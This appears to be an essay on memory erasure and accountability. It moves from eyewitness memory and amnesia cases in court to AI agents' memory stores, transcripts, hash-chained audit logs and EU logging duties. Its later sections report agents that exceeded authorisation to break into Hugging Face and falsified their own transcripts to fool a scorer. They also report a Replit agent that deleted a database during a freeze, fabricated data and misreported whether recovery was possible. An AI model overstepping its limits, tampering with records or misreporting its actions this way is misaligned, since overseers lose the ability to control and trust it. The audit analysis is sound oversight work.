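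All these trainees had been under great stress, so the 2013 study shows that such memories are easy to corrupt, but not that stress made them worse. It also suggests that an officer who showed the victim a photograph during her hour with the police artist could damage her evidence more than the pill would.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) combined earlier experiments on the effect of stress itself. High stress reduced both correct identifications and accurate recall, each with an effect size of 0.31. If witnesses under low stress identified the right person 50 times in 100, an effect of this size would reduce that to about 35 to 38.

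Memory researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. In *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, Marr and colleagues surveyed 73 experts. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* reports that 78 percent of those who study basic memory processes agreed that stress during an event improves memory for it, compared with 32 percent of those who study eyewitnesses. Both groups may be right, because they often test memory for different things, such as lists of words or numbers in basic research and crimes and faces in eyewitness research. Kolber cites evidence that witnesses can fix their attention on a weapon and notice less about the person holding it. A woman might therefore remember a man's knife vividly for the rest of her life but never have formed a good memory of his face.

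A poor memory can still be useful evidence. Suppose a frightened witness picks the culprit out of a line-up 35 percent of the time when he is there, and picks a particular innocent suspect 10 percent of the time when the culprit is absent. If the police initially thought their suspect had a 20 percent chance of being guilty, her choosing him should raise that to about 47 percent. That is a good reason to search his flat, but it is far too weak to convict him. Her memory would therefore be much more useful to the police than to the court, and the police would need it sooner.

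Juries may not be good at judging which treated witnesses have reliable memories. New Jersey judges tell jurors that high stress can make an identification less reliable. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* found that the instruction made people more doubtful of identifications in general without making them better at telling strong ones from weak ones. A warning about memory drugs might likewise lead jurors to distrust a treated witness whose memory was good.

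### How much evidence courts would lose

Propranolol would probably do little harm to eyewitness evidence. In most of the experiments where it weakened factual memory, people took it before they saw the material they were to remember, whereas a crime victim would take it afterwards. Later treatment also seems to leave factual memory intact. Kindt's volunteers lost their trained fear but kept the memory. According to the review *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?*, attempts to disrupt people's real traumatic memories after recall have had little effect. Chandler and colleagues consider the drug's effects on factual recall not yet established, although some case reports suggest that it may cause memory loss.

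Pitman told Harvard Magazine that the drug lets victims keep about as much memory as a bystander has. If he is right, the police have little reason to object, since a bystander's memory is the kind they want to preserve.

Drug treatment that blunts a witness's distress could also make her less credible in court, even if she had forgotten nothing, because mock jurors tend to find a visibly upset rape complainant more believable than a calm one. But *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* notes that stress at the time of recall generally impairs memory, so she might remember more if the courtroom frightened her less. Nobody has measured which effect would matter more.

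A drug that erased the whole attack would do much more damage, because even a victim who had helped make a sketch could not pick the man out of a line-up three weeks later or answer his lawyer's questions about the attack. Most prosecutions would still survive if the police had taken a careful statement and had other evidence. The serious losses would come in cases that depended on one person's detailed account, including many sexual assaults by men the victims knew, and in cases where only one person saw a stranger's face and there was no DNA or camera footage.

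In such a case the witness has a strong pro tanto duty to describe the man before she erases the memory, and the police have a duity to reach her quickly. Whether she should also wait for a line-up depends on how ill she is and how likely he is to attack again. If the police have a suspect and expect to arrest him within days, it is reasonable to ask her to endure a few more bad nights. If they have no idea who he is, she could wait for years and never see him in a line-up.

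## Wrongdoers who forget, and what accountability needs from memory

Suppose the driver of the van that killed the cyclist hit his head in the crash and remembers nothing of that day. The woman whose car he struck saw him run the red light, a camera filmed it, and the police found him behind the wheel. The cyclist's parents want him to account for their son's death. He tells them, truthfully, that he can't remember it.

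The President's Council on Bioethics claims that without memory, "both our own and that of others", moral responsibility would largely unravel. This combines the claim that accountability requires somebody to know what happened with the claim that the wrongdoer himself must remember it.

The claim that somebody has to know is hard to dispute. If there had been no camera and the woman had forgotten too, the parents would have had nobody to question. The driver would still have killed their son, but nobody could have done anything about it. His actual case tests the other claim, because everyone knows what he did and only he has forgotten it.

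### Three parts of accountability

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a full theory of responsibility has to explain three distinct conceptions of it. Adapted to the driver, they are:

- Attributability: running the light was his act.
- Answerability: the parents and the court may demand that he explain and justify it.
- Liability: he is open to sanctions, costs or correction, such as prison, a bill for damages or the loss of his licence. (Shoemaker calls roughly this part "accountability".)

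Philosophers disagree about how separate these are. Smith's (2012) reply, which shares the main title *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account. The distinction is useful here because amnesia can damage the driver's ability to explain what he did without changing who was driving.

Attributability does not seem to depend on the driver's memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to judge a person responsible is roughly to see his behaviour as arising, in the right way, from powers and capacities that he has and has exercised. The driver had those capacities at the junction and used them badly, and a blow to the head a second later can't change that. The Council itself says that Lady Macbeth, cured of her guilty torment, "would remain the murderess she was".

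Answerability depends on memory much more. The parents ask why he didn't brake. Phone records may show that he was reading a message, and a mechanic can test the brakes. But if he saw their son and gambled on getting through first, only he ever knew that. They may still put the question to him, but he can't give them a full answer. (A driver who remembers everything may not give them one either, since he can lie or refuse to speak.)

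Some kinds of liability are easy to settle. The owner of a damaged car can claim the cost of repairs whether or not the other driver remembers hitting it. Prison is more controversial, because many people feel uneasy about punishing someone for something he doesn't remember doing.

### Locke on punishing the forgetful

The English philosopher John Locke based a theory on that unease in 1694. He distinguished a man, who is a living human being, from a person, who is a conscious self. Someone is the same person who did a past act only if he can be conscious of having done it. If nothing could ever make the driver conscious of the crash again, he would be the same man who ran the light but not the same person. On Locke's view, punishing him would be like punishing someone for what his twin had done.

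Locke thought courts were right to punish drunkards for things they could not remember, because a prosecutor can prove what a drunkard did, but the drunkard can't prove that he has forgotten it. But Locke expected that on Judgement Day, when everyone's secrets are known, nobody would have to answer for what he knew nothing of. On this view, real amnesia excuses a wrongdoer, and human courts ignore it only because they can't detect it.

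Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, found a contradiction in this a century later. He imagined a general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. When he captured it, he remembered being flogged as a boy, but he has since forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, yet the general is not the same person as the boy. Philosophers usually resolve this by saying that overlapping memories are enough to connect a person to his past. By that standard, the driver is the same person as the man at the wheel, because he remembers the week before the crash, as the man at the wheel did.

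Pruss (2025) tests Locke's view by applying it to rewards. Suppose a woman carries a child out of a burning house and a falling beam destroys her memory of doing it. She still deserves a medal. If amnesia doesn't automatically cancel what people deserve for acting well, Pruss argues, it doesn't automatically cancel what they deserve for acting badly. A defender of Locke could reply that we give medals readily because an undeserved one hurts nobody. But the town would give her the medal because it thought she had earned it, not out of generosity.

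McDougal (2024), in *Amnesia and Punishment*, points out that if deserving punishment depended on remembering the crime, offenders could control how much they deserved. A murderer could stop deserving punishment by taking a pill that erased the memory. McDougal traces the unease about punishing offenders who have forgotten their crimes to reasons for mercy, which means giving someone less punishment than he deserves. An offender who can't recover his old motives can't fully understand how he brought the punishment on himself, or fit what he did into the story of his life.

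This explains the unease better than Locke does. It lets a judge say the driver deserves three years and then sentence him to two. It also lets the judge refuse mercy to somebody who forgot on purpose.

### A robber with no memory of the robbery

One evening in October 1964, two men in Washington robbed Gerald Fells at gunpoint and took his car. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy. The police chased the stolen car until it hit a tree, killing one of the men inside. The other, Robert Wilson, fractured his skull and lay unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost his memory of everything between the afternoon of the robberies and when he woke up. A pharmacy employee identified him, and there was a gun in the wreck.

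The prosecution conceded that his amnesia was real, so nobody could use Locke's excuse that courts can't tell. A judge convicted him anyway. In *Wilson v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, treated the amnesia as a question of fair trial. Wilson could not tell his lawyer where he had been that night or testify about it. The court sent the case back and told the trial judge to consider:

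- how far the amnesia had hampered Wilson in helping his lawyer and in testifying
- how far the defence could reconstruct the events, including any alibi, from other sources, and how much the government had helped
- how strong the prosecution's case was
- anything else that affected the fairness of the trial.

If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge had to presume that he would have done so.

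Judge Leventhal would have let the conviction stand. He accepted that Wilson might have testified that his dead companion had forced him to take part, but saw no reasonable prospect of such a defence. He compared Wilson to a man who was too drunk to remember his crime, and thought Wilson could even be "asked to hold himself to account if he is a man of conscience".

Judge Fahy dissented. He thought the trial was much like trying Wilson in his absence, because Wilson could say nothing about the whole period. But he wrote that the injuries would not relieve Wilson of responsibility if a court could try him fairly. The judges disagreed about whether Wilson could answer the charge, but not about whether he would still be responsible for the robberies.

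Other American courts have also refused to treat amnesia as a complete bar to trial. In *United States v. Swanson*, a federal appeals court said in 1978 that every court to consider the problem had reached this conclusion, and the Colorado Supreme Court later agreed. The courts differ about procedure. The *Wilson* court wanted a judge to predict before the trial whether it would be fair and to check afterwards whether it had been. Another federal appeals court declined to adopt this two-step approach, according to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*. The later check seems worth having, since it is hard to tell what a missing memory might have contributed until the other evidence has been presented.

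### Understanding without remembering

A fair trial does not settle whether the state may punish someone who later forgets his crime. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985 and was sentenced to death. Thirty years later he had a series of strokes, developed dementia, and said he could no longer remember the killing.

The US Constitution forbids a state to execute a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why the state wants to execute him. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this rule concerns "understanding, not memory". The Court reasoned that you have probably forgotten your first day at school, but if your mother told you that the school had sent you home for hitting a classmate, you would have no trouble understanding the story. Likewise, a prisoner who has forgotten a murder can learn what he did and understand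 why the state wants to punish him.

Memory loss can still matter under this rule if it combines with other problems to prevent understanding. For example, a prisoner might forget each explanation soon after hearing it. The Court sent the case back to Alabama without deciding whether Madison himself understood.

A follower of Locke would reply that Madison might understand his punishment only as he would understand a stranger's. The school example doesn't fully answer this, because hardly anyone minds learning that he hit a classmate at the age of five or thinks he still deserves punishment for it. The ruling settles only what the Constitution allows, so a governor who thinks that Madison can't connect himself with the murder can still show him mercy.

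### When forgetting looks like guilt

Unusually, everyone believed Wilson. *Punishing the Crime of Forgetting* (Shaw and Loftus, 2020) describes how detectives and jurors often treat ordinary forgetting as a sign of guilt.

They focus mainly on alibis. In one experiment they cite, people were asked where they had been on a particular afternoon three weeks earlier, and asked again a week later. Nearly half gave inconsistent accounts. In another, people had two days to check their own alibis, and 36 percent had to correct them. Yet in a third study, more than 88 percent of participants agreed that a defendant who changes his story after a police interview is "probably lying".

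Ronald Cotton, whom Jennifer Thompson wrongly identified as her rapist, made this kind of mistake. He told the police he had been with friends, then realised he had mixed up two weekends and had been with his mother. The change made investigators suspicious.

These findings concern innocent people with poor alibis, so they don't show how jurors treat offenders who have really forgotten a crime. But they suggest that the van driver would struggle to convince a jury of his amnesia without medical evidence. They also show that memory is valuable to the accused, because an innocent man may need to remember the night of the crime to avoid conviction.

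### Erasing one's own crime

Now suppose the driver did not hit his head. He remembers reading a message as he entered the junction, and he takes a drug that erases the memory before the police can question him.

Even people who would let the woman erase her memory of the crash tend to condemn him. Nakazawa and colleagues, who think that people own their memories, still refuse to let "F", a murderer, erase his memory of the murder. Erasing it would give F an unfair advantage when he testified. They call the erasure "even more immoral" because it is a way of destroying evidence. It is very hard to believe that the erasure is worse than the murder, if that is what they mean. It is much more plausible that F commits a further wrong by erasing his memory, as he would by burning a bloodstained coat that he owned.

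The comparison with a coat is not perfect, because police can seize a coat, but courts in many countries can't make the accused testify. If F kept quiet, the court would learn no more from him than if he had erased the memory. But if he still remembers, he might change his mind ten years later and tell the family where he hid the body. If he has erased the memory and nobody else knows, they may never find out.

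Forgetting on purpose is also a poor excuse for being unable to answer. Fahy, the judge most sympathetic to Wilson, stressed that Wilson had not meant to destroy his memory and had no reason to expect that he would. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) discusses the "tracing account", on which people are to blame for forgetting something because of an earlier intentional action, and argues that it can't explain every case of blameworthy forgetting. One case that is hard to explain this way comes from the Council, which describes a man who forgets his child in a car by mistake. But the account easily covers the driver with the pill, since he swallowed it in order to forget.

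Nakazawa and colleagues extend their ban to memories of any illegal or unethical behaviour, which is too broad. It would cover a man who killed someone at nineteen, confessed, answered every question the victim's family asked, served twenty years, and still wakes up screaming. The Council itself lists a person's own awful deeds among the causes of traumatic memories. A blunting drug would leave him able to answer further questions, so the argument from evidence gives no reason to deny it to him. It gives only a weak reason against erasure, which is that the family might think of something else to ask.

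### Remorse, apology and learning

The family might still object that he has no right to feel better. They would then be asking for remorse, which a wrongdoer may also lose when he forgets.

In February 2008 Maciej Zientarski, a Polish television presenter, was test-driving a Ferrari at about three times the speed limit when he hit the pillar of a bridge. His friend, a motoring journalist, died. Zientarski spent a month in a coma and lost all memory of the previous two years. As the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Amnesia and remorse* recounts, the prosecutor argued that his lack of remorse called for a heavier sentence. Zientarski agreed that he felt none, but said he wanted to feel it. It was as though someone had told him the plot of a film in which he was the villain. He hung pictures of the car before the crash, the car after it, and his friend's grave on his bedroom wall, and looked at them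 hoping to feel something. He received three years in prison.

The prosecutor was too harsh. Remorse counts in an offender's favour because it shows he understands the wrong and cares about the person he harmed, and Zientarski was plainly trying to do both. The post suggests that being troubled by his own lack of remorse may be the most anyone could expect of him.

People can feel remorse for things they don't remember doing. Those who learn what they said to a friend during a drunken evening are often mortified. Zientarski's difficulty was greater because he had lost two years and could not recognise himself as someone who took such risks. His injuries may also have dulled his emotions. Still, memory makes remorse much easier, and a man who takes a pill to escape a memory can't say, as Zientarski could, that he lost it by accident.

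An apology depends less on memory. The injured van driver can watch the film, accept that he killed the cyclist, and tell the parents that it was wrong and that he is sorry. They may find this unsatisfying, because he can't tell them whether he saw their son. The Council adds that without memory there could be no forgiveness. This is true of the parents' memory, since they can't forgive a death they have forgotten, but they can forgive a driver who doesn't remember it.

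Forgetting may also make it harder to learn from a wrong. A driver who remembers the sound of the impact may slow down at every amber light for the rest of his life. If he has only read about the collision, he may know he should slow down and still not do it, especially if he can't believe he was so reckless. The Council fears that criminals will take memory drugs after one crime and before the next. It offers no evidence that offenders who forget are more likely to reoffend, but the worry is reasonable enough to study. A court can partly compensate by taking away the driver's licence or ordering him to retrain.

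The driver's own memory therefore matters most when people want him to explain himself:

| Part of accountability | Own memory needed | Record enough | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | No | Yes, if it shows who acted and in what state of mind | Locke ties a past act to a person through consciousness of it |
| Answerability | Often, for motives and excuses that nobody else knew | Usually for what happened, less often for why | Whether a trial is fair when the accused can't give his own account |
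| Liability | No, though he should be able to understand why he is being punished | Yes for compensation, and for punishment after a fair trial | Whether genuine amnesia is a reason for mercy |

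## What an AI agent remembers and what others record about it

The van driver's memory of the crash existed only in his head, so when he lost it nobody could get it back. Records of an AI agent's past can be stored in several places at once, and people can copy, read or delete each one separately. Wiping an agent's memory may therefore destroy nothing that anyone else needs, or it may destroy the only evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

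Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays money back through the shop's bank. On Tuesday it pays £900 to a man who never bought anything, and on Friday the shop's owner notices.

### Where the owner can look

The agent runs on a language model, which produces text using billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, and they hold whatever it has learned. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, calls this parametric memory. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent works, so Tuesday's refund did not change them. If the developer later trains a new version on records of the agent's work, the refund may influence that version slightly, but nobody will be able to look it up in the weights.

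While the agent works, the model also has a working context, which is the text it can draw on. On Tuesday this included the owner's instructions, the man's email, the results of a search for his order and the agent's own earlier steps. The context usually disappears when the session ends. Models can now handle far longer contexts than before, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer context carries nothing over to the next session. A longer context also gives an operator no way to delete one item or control who sees it.

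Many agents therefore have a memory store, a set of files or a database where they save notes to search later. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes agents that store past attempts, failures and working methods so that they do better next time. The shop's agent might have noted in March that customers who quote an order number are genuine, then relied on that note on Tuesday. The owner can read and correct the store, but the agent can delete its own notes only if he has given it permission.

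The software that runs the agent also saves a transcript of each session. The transcript contains the text the model received, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and every instruction it sent to another program, along with each result. The agent writes much of this text, but it normally can't open or change the saved file. The owner may not have the full reasoning either, because some developers show customers only a summary.

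Finally, the agent leaves traces on other people's systems. The bank has a record of the £900 payment, and the man's email provider has copies of his messages. Neither the agent nor the owner can delete those.

| Where the past is held | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, by training | The model uses them, but nobody can look up a particular event | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model |
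| Working context | The operator, the user, the agent and its tools | The agent, and usually the operator | The software, when the session ends or space runs out |
| Memory store | The agent and anyone the operator allows | The agent and the operator | The operator, and the agent if it has permission |
| Transcript | The software that runs the agent | The operator, the developer or both | Whoever stores it |
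| Logs on other systems | The owners of those systems | Those owners and anyone they show | Those owners |

The memory store is agent memory and the bank's log is an external record, because the agent can later use the store but not the log. An operator can change what the agent has access to. If the owner gave the agent a tool for searching old transcripts, the transcripts would become part of its memory too.

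### Wiping the memory and deleting the record

On Friday the owner can clear the agent's memory store, delete Tuesday's transcript, do both or do neither.

| | Transcript kept | Transcript deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory kept** | The agent still trusts anyone with an order number, and the owner can find out why it paid | The agent still trusts anyone with an order number, and an outsider has little to examine |
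| **Memory wiped** | The agent no longer relies on the note, and the owner can still find out why it paid | The agent no longer relies on the note, and the bank's log shows only that it paid |

Wiping the agent's memory and keeping the transcript puts the shop in the same position as the old woman's town after she had recorded her testimony and taken the drug. She had to make her recording specially, whereas the shop's software makes a transcript automatically. The March note is also evidence, so the owner needs to copy it before he clears the memory. Otherwise, the transcript may show that the agent consulted a note but not who wrote it or when.

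Deleting the transcript but keeping the memory is the most worrying combination for anyone the agent has harmed. The shop keeps an agent that has learned from its past, and nobody outside the shop can check what the agent learned or did.

### How a log can show that someone changed it

If the shop's insurer asks about the £900, the owner may be tempted to edit the log before handing it over. Such an edit can be exposed with a hash function, which turns any text into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one.

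In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it. A toy version starts from 0 and computes each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the refund amount, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 0 × 3 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | £900 | 40 × 3 + 900 = 1,020 | 20 |
| 3 | £15 | 20 × 3 + 15 = 75 | 75 |

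Now the owner changes £900 to £9. The second fingerprint should then be 29, because 40 × 3 + 9 = 129, so anyone who redoes the sum will see that 20 is wrong. If he corrects it to 29, the third fingerprint no longer fits, because 29 × 3 + 15 = 102, which gives 02. If he corrects that too, the whole chain is consistent again. Others can therefore detect the change only if somebody besides the owner already has the last fingerprint. If the shop sends it to the insurer every evening, the insurer will have 75 on file and will notice when the owner's log ends in 02.

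The toy rule is easy to cheat, because the owner could also change the third refund to £88 and the last fingerprint would be 75 again. Real hash functions produce numbers of up to about 78 digits and are designed to make finding such a match infeasible.

The technique is much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' sessions, traces it to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who linked fingerprints to prove when a document existed. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later designed logs for computers that an intruder might take over. An intruder who does so can write false entries from then on, but can't alter earlier ones without leaving signs.

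Someone checking one entry among a million in a chain has to work through many others, which may contain other customers' details. A hash tree avoids this. The software puts the million fingerprints in pairs and makes one new fingerprint from each pair, which leaves 500,000. It repeats this until, after 20 rounds, only one is left, called the root. To prove that the £900 refund is in the log, the shop shows the insurer that entry and the fingerprint it was paired with in each round. The insurer combines these 20 fingerprints with the entry's own, one after another, and checks that the result is the root.

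Doubling the size of the log adds one more round. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such trees for recording agents' actions, cites a finding that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 kilobytes. Similar trees already protect the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

### What the fingerprints leave out

These checks show that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them, but not that the software recorded everything or that what it recorded was true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that exposes any change, deletion or reordering of entries, but explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. If the £900 refund never reached the recorder, every fingerprint will still match.

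*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that the software running an agent kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software caught all 28. Testing more cases would hardly improve the chain's result, because a hash chain detects changes to recorded entries and so cannot reveal an action that was never recorded.

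It is therefore easier to prove from a log that an agent broke a rule than that it broke none. One genuine entry, together with a full list of the agent's permissions, can prove a breach. To rule out any breach, an investigator needs independent records that would have shown one.

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. If the software records that the man sent a receipt when he didn't, the chain will preserve that record.

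It therefore matters who keeps the log. A company can keep its own sealed log, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the company. The bank's record of the £900 is more convincing, because the bank has no obvious reason to protect the shop. Independent records can also clear the innocent, and one could have supported Ronald Cotton's alibi. *AUDITA* (2026) describes PeerReview, an older method in which the computers in a network sign every message into logs that witnesses audit. Any fault the audit detects can be traced to the machine responsible, and the logs can always be used to disprove a false accusation against a machine that worked properly.

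### The legal duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct record-keeping duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially privacy law, provides otherwise.

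None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems the Act lists as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the date as 2 August 2028.

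Even then the duties will be modest. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. A rejected job applicant who first suspects discrimination a year later may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, although *AUDITA* mentions a draft internet standard for hash-chained agent records that its drafters have matched to that article. These articles cover only logs, so an operator who keeps the logs may wipe everything the agent itself can remember.

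Under American law, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must preserve relevant electronic records, which would include an agent's transcripts and could include its memory store. If the company loses them and they can't be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The court can presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve records protects people who complain early, but an owner who deletes transcripts every month, before anyone has complained, may have done nothing wrong.

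### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the exercises were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

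According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the attack through its own AI-assisted monitoring. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies worked this out. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had left in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies identified the attackers by matching records they had kept separately, without needing an agent to confess.

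The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. Their main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

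#### Conduct

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They matched 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them, traced six more to a likely agent, and could not explain the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

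The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by nine hours. With these estimates, the investigators could follow a discovery from the agent that made it to the agents that used it.

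While the agents were running, the message board was a memory they shared, and some apparently saved copies of their notes there. This was useful because the system occasionally reset an agent to an earlier state, which erased its recent memory and the matching part of its transcript but left its messages on the board. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but, according to its reasoning, did not remember sending. When OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the copy became an external record.

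#### Motive

METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 were interested in the program that would score their work, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, not to steal answers. They had no time to check the labels closely, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern.

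A log of actions alone would have been very hard to interpret. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. They kept going because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

The same belief explains why many agents tried to falsify their transcripts. In the cases METR examined, the agents' reasoning about changing transcripts was always about fooling the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid detection by people. An investigator who saw only the attempts might reasonably suppose that the agents were hiding from their human supervisors.

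The agents' written reasoning also counts against them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others recognised that the attack went beyond their task. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it tried to. All of this is evidence of motive only as far as an agent's written reasoning reliably shows why it acts, which is open to question.

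#### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI decided which transcripts the investigators saw. On the first visit they worked with about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later calculated that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR learned only then that some agents had succeeded in falsifying entries. A report based on the earlier transcripts would have missed this even if they were all genuine and unaltered.

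At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false entries. In one, the agent appears to run a harmless command and get a strange reply, but the command never ran. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entry was already false when the software wrote it. The examples METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR also could not be sure that the message board was intact, because agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy. It thought tampering was unlikely because it had seen agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

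Three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on that same model. METR reports that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

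They also could not question the internal research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model because OpenAI never intended to release it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Some questions remained unanswered for lack of evidence, such as why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

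The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI says it trained the internal model while agents were already using an earlier, unplanned message board. If the model picked up the habit then, part of the explanation is in its weights. OpenAI has kept the weights in restricted storage, so researchers with access could still run experiments on them, but they could not look up when the habit began.

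## Whether an AI agent must itself remember to be held accountable

On Friday evening the shop's owner copies the agent's memory store and Tuesday's transcript onto a drive the agent can't reach, then clears the store. On Monday the agent goes back to handling refunds. Nothing in its context or notes mentions the £900 payment, so if the owner asks about it, the agent can only reply that it knows of no such payment.

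If his copies include everything the agent read, wrote and did on Tuesday, does the agent's forgetting make anyone harder to hold to account?

### Who answers for the refund

The van driver who lost his memory was the person the cyclist's parents wanted to question, but people usually have to explain an agent's mistakes. The shop's insurer will ask the owner why he let software pay out £900 without anyone's approval. The owner may ask the developer why its model accepted such an unconvincing story, and the police may want to talk to the man who wrote the email. Wiping the agent's memory doesn't change what any of them knows or did. It can affect their accountability only by removing evidence, such as the March note instructing the agent to trust order numbers.

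Much of what they have to explain was never in the agent's memory. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring against agents' mistakes, proposes air-crash investigation as the standard to aim for. Crash investigators almost always look beyond the technical failure to the organisation's decisions about maintenance, training and communication. The shop's agent can't say why the owner set no spending limit, because nobody told it.

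Companies have answered for their agents in much this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found four incidents in which a misconfigured security test had connected Claude to the open internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents as well. METR can do this whether or not any running copy of Claude remembers the tests.

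For developers, operators and users, then, the agent's memory matters only as evidence, and its value depends on how much anyone can trust what an agent says about itself.

### Two agents that explained their mistakes

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Lemkin, it also fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. The agent later called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025).

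When Lemkin asked whether he could recover the data, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback and it worked, according to his posts in the AI Incident Database. Fortune (2025) reports that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options he had.

The agent could apparently still read the record of what it had done, so it was as well placed to testify as an agent can be. But it was wrong about what its user most needed to know, and he discovered this by testing the system instead of questioning the agent further. Its claim to have panicked is no better supported. People often say they panicked when explaining a sudden mistake, so a model trained on what people write could produce the phrase whatever had happened inside it.

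Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The company also began separating test databases from live ones automatically. The agent didn't need to remember anything for Replit to take these steps. Recovering the data may even remove the agent's memory, because a rollback also reverses the "AI conversation context", according to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack. A user in Lemkin's position should therefore save the conversation before rolling back, and Lemkin had posted screenshots.

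*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a better-documented case from a university laboratory in Cincinnati. An agent recommended installing some new software tools, and a second agent, which reviewed the first one's work, objected. The head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then ordered the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the order.

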